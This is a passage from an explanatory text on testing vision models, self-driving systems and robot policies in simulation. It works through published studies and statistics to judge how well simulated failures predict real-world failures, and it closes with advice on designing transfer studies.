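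Even a small $d_1$ wouldn't help much with rare failures. If the simulated error rate is 0.1%, $d_1$ is 0.02 and the labels agree, the real error rate is at most 2.1%, which is 21 times the simulated rate. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives a lower bound, but here it is below zero, so the theorem doesn't rule out that every simulated failure disappears in reality.

More fundamentally, the theorem is about averages over two distributions, while a search returns individual cases. Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and add that the theorem covers only classification into two classes. An experiment is needed to determine whether a particular failure also occurs in the real world.

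### Recreating renders in a real room

Leclerc and colleagues used 3DB to test whether simulated failures occur in the real world. They set up a studio, built a 3D copy of it, and collected real objects that had matching 3D models. For each object, they selected ten renders in realistic poses, five that ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it got wrong.

The researchers then recreated each render with a real object. A phone app laid a translucent copy of the render over the camera view so that they could line up the object before photographing it. In 85% of the pairs of renders and photographs, the network was either right on both images or wrong on both.

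Because the design is balanced, this figure reveals more than it seems to. Let $F$ be the share of simulated failures that were also failures in the photographs, and $S$ the share of simulated successes that were also successes. With equal numbers of each,

$$\frac{F+S}{2}=0.85,\qquad\text{so}\qquad F+S=1.70.$$

$F$ and $S$ add up to 1.70 and neither can exceed 1, so both must be at least 0.70. The network failed on a share $F$ of the photographs that matched simulated failures and $1-S$ of those that matched simulated successes. The difference between these two failure rates is $F+S-1$, or 70 percentage points, which is strong evidence that, in this room, the renders predicted how the network would do on the photographs.

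Agreement tended to be lower for metallic objects, such as the hammer and the drill. Ordinary 3D scanning can't capture how reflective a surface is, and it tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour. Leclerc and colleagues adjusted the materials by hand and suggest that more careful tuning might raise agreement further.

The bowl and the mug were among the objects whose simulated failures more reliably occurred in the real world. ResNet-18 had rarely recognised the 3D bowl or mug even on a plain white background, which made the 3D models look suspect. But if the studio test used the same 3D models, the network probably does struggle with that particular bowl and mug.

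However, these conditions were close to ideal. The researchers had modelled the room's geometry, materials and lighting specifically for the comparison, whereas most simulated scenes have no real counterpart. They also took only one photograph per render and don't explain how they chose the five failures for each object.

### False alarms and missed failures

A balanced sample is good for comparing simulated failures with simulated successes, but failures are usually much rarer than successes. Suppose that 85% agreement holds for both kinds, and that 5% of simulated scenes fail. Out of 2,000 scenes, the results would be:

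| | Fails in reality | Works in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Works in simulation | 285 | 1,615 | 1,900 |
| Total | 370 | 1,630 | 2,000 |

The real failure rate was 18.5% (370 in 2,000), compared with 5% in simulation. The simulator predicted 85 of the 370 real failures (23%).

The 15 scenes that fail only in simulation are false alarms, and the 285 that fail only in reality are missed failures. False alarms waste effort, because engineers may retrain a model to cope with a quirk of the renderer. A tester can detect them by recreating the failures that a search finds in the real world. Missed failures are more dangerous and harder to detect, because the tester has to recreate scenes that the model handled correctly in simulation.

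Very different values of $S$ and $F$ can produce the same 85% agreement in a balanced sample. If only 70% of simulated failures recur but every simulated success holds, the real failure rate in this example is 3.5% and the simulator misses no real failures. If every simulated failure recurs but only 70% of simulated successes hold, the real failure rate is 33.5% and the simulator misses 85% of the failures. Leclerc and colleagues plot the two shares separately for each object. They call $S$ the positive predictive value and $F$ the negative predictive value because they treat a correct classification as the positive result.

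### Recreating car interiors

Sorokin and Friedl recreated and photographed 53 of ISU-Test's rendered scenes in a real vehicle. They sampled the scenes at random from both failing and passing tests of ISU-Flash, the lighter of the two BMW prototypes. Three participants played the driver, and a doll stood in for the baby. Three people who hadn't worked on ISU-Test compared each photograph with its render and judged, by majority vote, that the photograph and render showed the same scene in all 53 pairs.

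The researchers then ran ISU-Flash three times on each image and took its most common answer for each of 12 features, such as the seat belt or the suitcase. They report an agreement rate of 89%.

Because this figure counts features rather than scenes, it isn't comparable to 3DB's 85%. The 53 scenes and 12 features give 636 pairs of answers, and the two answers differed in about 70 of them. Most of the agreement probably comes from easy questions that the model answered correctly both times.

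Suppose the model got 32 of the 636 answers wrong on the renders. If it got all 32 right in the real car but got 38 others wrong, the agreement rate would still be 89%. Someone who ignored the simulator and predicted that every real answer would be right would then be correct 94% of the time.

The share of simulated errors that recurred is

$$\frac{\text{wrong in both}}{\text{wrong in both}+\text{wrong only in simulation}}.$$

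Sorokin and Friedl chart both outcomes for every scene and feature, but the only overall figure they report is the combined 89%. Because that agreement comes mostly from correct answers, it can't establish their conclusion that the failures largely transfer to physical settings, though the conclusion may be true.

The 89% agreement rate is also for individual answers, whereas the strict oracle depends on agreement across whole scenes. If disagreements were spread evenly and independently, all 12 answers would agree in only about a quarter of the scenes, since $0.89^{12}\approx 0.25$. The real share is probably higher, because disagreements clustered on certain features. Answers about emotion, gender and the presence of a phone differed in only about 2% of cases. Suitcases in the back were harder, perhaps because the front seats partly hid them. Seat belts worn over a black shirt were also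 harder, and the researchers suggest this is because a black belt is easy to overlook there in the renders.

They also tried making the renders look more like photographs with neural style transfer, which changes an image's colours and textures but is meant to keep its content. This raised agreement by 2.6%, or about 17 of the 636 answers if that figure means percentage points.

### Photographs chosen because they failed

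Alcorn and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from real failures to simulated ones. They collected 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified, five for each of their 30 objects. They removed the object from each photograph, filled in the background, and rendered the 3D version in the same place and pose.

The network also got 98.3% of the renders wrong when the photograph showed an unusual view, but it classified about 45% correctly when the photograph looked like a typical ImageNet picture. Alcorn and colleagues take this as confirmation that their renders are realistic and that the misleading poses exist in the real world.

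The photographs prove that the network fails on some real pictures of strange poses. They are weaker evidence about transfer than a planned recreation, because the network was already known to get every one of them wrong. The researchers could therefore estimate how often real failures also appear in simulation, but not how often simulated failures appear in reality. To estimate that, they would have needed to start from the renders, or at least include photographs that the network got right.

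The 98.3% figure also needs a baseline. Inception-v3 misclassified about 97% of random poses for the median object, so almost any render in a strange pose would probably have "matched" a failed photograph. The 45% figure is more informative. It means the simulator missed nearly half of the failures on ordinary-looking photographs, presumably because those failures depended on something other than pose.

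A smaller comparison in the same paper avoids some of this selection. For 17 other objects, the researchers matched renders to 56 photographs that they hadn't chosen for being misclassified. The network gave the same top answer for the photograph and the render in 40 of the 56 pairs (71%). This test is stricter than checking whether both answers were right or both were wrong, because two different wrong answers count as a mismatch.

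### From simulation to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used simulation to select cases for the test track. They used Scenic and VerifAI to test a car running Apollo, an open-source driving system, in a digital copy of a test site in California. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated, and walked on. The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated.

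A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so this threshold leaves only a small gap between the bumper and the pedestrian. About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe.

The researchers chose seven settings for the track: two that failed in simulation, three that passed but lay close to failing settings, and two that passed with only safe settings around them. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and the runs took another half day. These are the closest distances between the two centres, in metres:

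| Setting | Simulation | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing 1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Failing 2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

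On the track, five of the eight runs with settings that had failed in simulation were unsafe, including one collision, compared with one of the 15 runs with settings that had passed. If the runs were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But repeated runs of one setting aren't fully independent, and only two failing settings were tested, both from the same cluster. The result is good evidence that simulation can point to dangerous settings, but 62.5% is a very imprecise estimate of how often simulated failures recur on the track.

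The one surprise among the passing settings was a near miss at 1.94 metres in the real world. In simulation, the car had kept 5.85 metres away, further than in one of the settings classed as safe. The failures of similar settings should have warned a tester. This is only one case, but it suggests checking the results of similar settings as well as a setting's own score.

The first failing setting produced a collision in one run and a gap of more than six metres in another, so someone who had tried it only once might have concluded either that the failure transferred perfectly or that it didn't exist.

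Some of the variation arose because the platform couldn't trigger itself at the right moment, so a person started it by hand when a countdown ended. To separate this from other differences, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs, measured how the pedestrian had actually moved, and simulated each run five more times with that movement. The simulated and real paths of the car still differed by a maximum of about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, on a measure that combines errors in position and timing, while repeated simulations of the same run differed from one another by about 1 to 4. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope poorly.

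Unsafe runs of the same setting can have different causes. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In the next unsafe run of that setting, the problem was in planning, and the car switched between yielding and trying to pass first. Of the six unsafe track runs, the researchers attribute one to perception, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's movement, and four to planning. The study is therefore stronger evidence about driving systems as a whole than about trained vision models.

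### Predicting how robots will do

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) run a robot's control policy under normal conditions and predict how well it will perform under changed ones. They edit pictures of normal scenes, for example by altering the surroundings, and use an anomaly detector to judge how unfamiliar each edited picture is.

Conformal prediction sets the detector's threshold and limits the rate of false alarms. Suppose the tester has anomaly scores for 99 normal scenes and flags any new scene that scores above the 95th lowest. The chance of flagging another normal scene from the same source is then at most 5%. This guarantee covers only normal scenes and doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses, because a robot can drop an object in a scene that looks ordinary. The robot may also succeed in an unfamiliar scene.

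*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), a later study with some of the same authors, simulates the whole task instead of judging its first picture. The simulator is Veo 2, a video generator that Google DeepMind fine-tuned on robot recordings. It takes the current camera images and the robot's planned movements, and generates what the robot's four cameras would show next. The policy reacts to those images, and the loop continues for eight seconds.

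The team compared the simulator with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks. In familiar conditions, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately. The predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones, but were lower.

The researchers then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. They recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. If the correlation covers only these four conditions, though, a value at least that high would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

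The study also measures ranking errors with a score called mean maximum rank violation. For real success rates $R_1,\dots,R_n$,

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_i\max_j\ |R_i-R_j|\,\mathbf{1}[\text{simulation orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}].$$

Suppose three conditions have real success rates of 80%, 70% and 30%, and the simulator predicts 40%, 45% and 10%. It ranks the first two, whose real rates differ by 0.10, in the wrong order and places the third correctly. The score is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3, or about 0.07, close to the 0.06 that Choromanski and colleagues report for the best policy. Yet the predictions in this example are 20 to 40 percentage points too low. A team can therefore use a simulator with a good score to choose between policies or decide which condition to work on, but not to estimate how often the robot will fail.

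Low predicted success rates also suggest that some simulated failures are false alarms. The researchers show a video in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another, and say that contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate. A search for failures could easily collect such glitches. Accurate rankings can't rule this out, because the simulator may predict two policies' average success rates correctly even if it is wrong about which individual attempts fail.

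Choromanski and colleagues checked some individual failures. They generated scenes containing a hazard and looked for unsafe behaviour in the simulated videos. In one video, a robot told to grab a red block touched a person's hand, and in another, it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. Both failures also occurred when the team recreated the scenes with physical props. This confirms that the simulator can find real hazards, but the study reports no matching set of scenes that the simulator predicted would be safe.

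Other comparisons have found less agreement between simulated and real results. ControlFace10k gave misleading rankings of face-recognition models, and Wiles and colleagues found many mistakes on generated images that they didn't find again in web photographs. A simulator that works well for one model and task should be checked again before anyone relies on it for another.

### Designing a transfer study

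A tester should choose the cases and write down the expected result for each before running real tests. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to keep adjusting a scene until the expected failure appears. The people who arrange the scene shouldn't know which result the simulator predicted. The cases should be a random sample of the simulated failures and successes, or of each cluster if the search found many near-duplicates.

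Successes deserve more of the budget than they usually get. If a share $s$ of simulated scenes fail, a share $F$ of those also fail in reality, and a share $M$ of the simulated successes fail in reality, the real failure rate is

$$sF+(1-s)M.$$

In the earlier example, $s$ is 5%, $F$ is 85% and $M$ is 15%. If the tester recreates 100 failures and 100 successes, each of the two measured shares is uncertain by about 7 percentage points. The failures add only about 0.35 points of uncertainty to the estimate of the real failure rate, because they make up so little of the total, while the successes add about 6.7 points. Recreating more failures would therefore hardly improve the estimate.

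Each case also needs several trials, as the test track showed. If a setting causes a failure half the time, one trial has a 50% chance of missing it, but four trials have only about a 6% chance of all missing it. The report should give the number of failures per setting, so readers can tell settings that always cause failures from those that sometimes do.

For the face-verification model, a tester could photograph 30 volunteers from the front, then in the head positions and lighting that the search flagged, and again in some that it didn't. This would show whether the angles and light levels matter on real faces, but it wouldn't test the search's findings about jaw shape or skin texture, which the tester can't adjust on a volunteer. The tester should report the results separately for each type of failure. If dim profiles cause a rejection for 26 of the 30 volunteers and bright profiles for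 only 4, an average recurrence rate of 50% would hide the difference.
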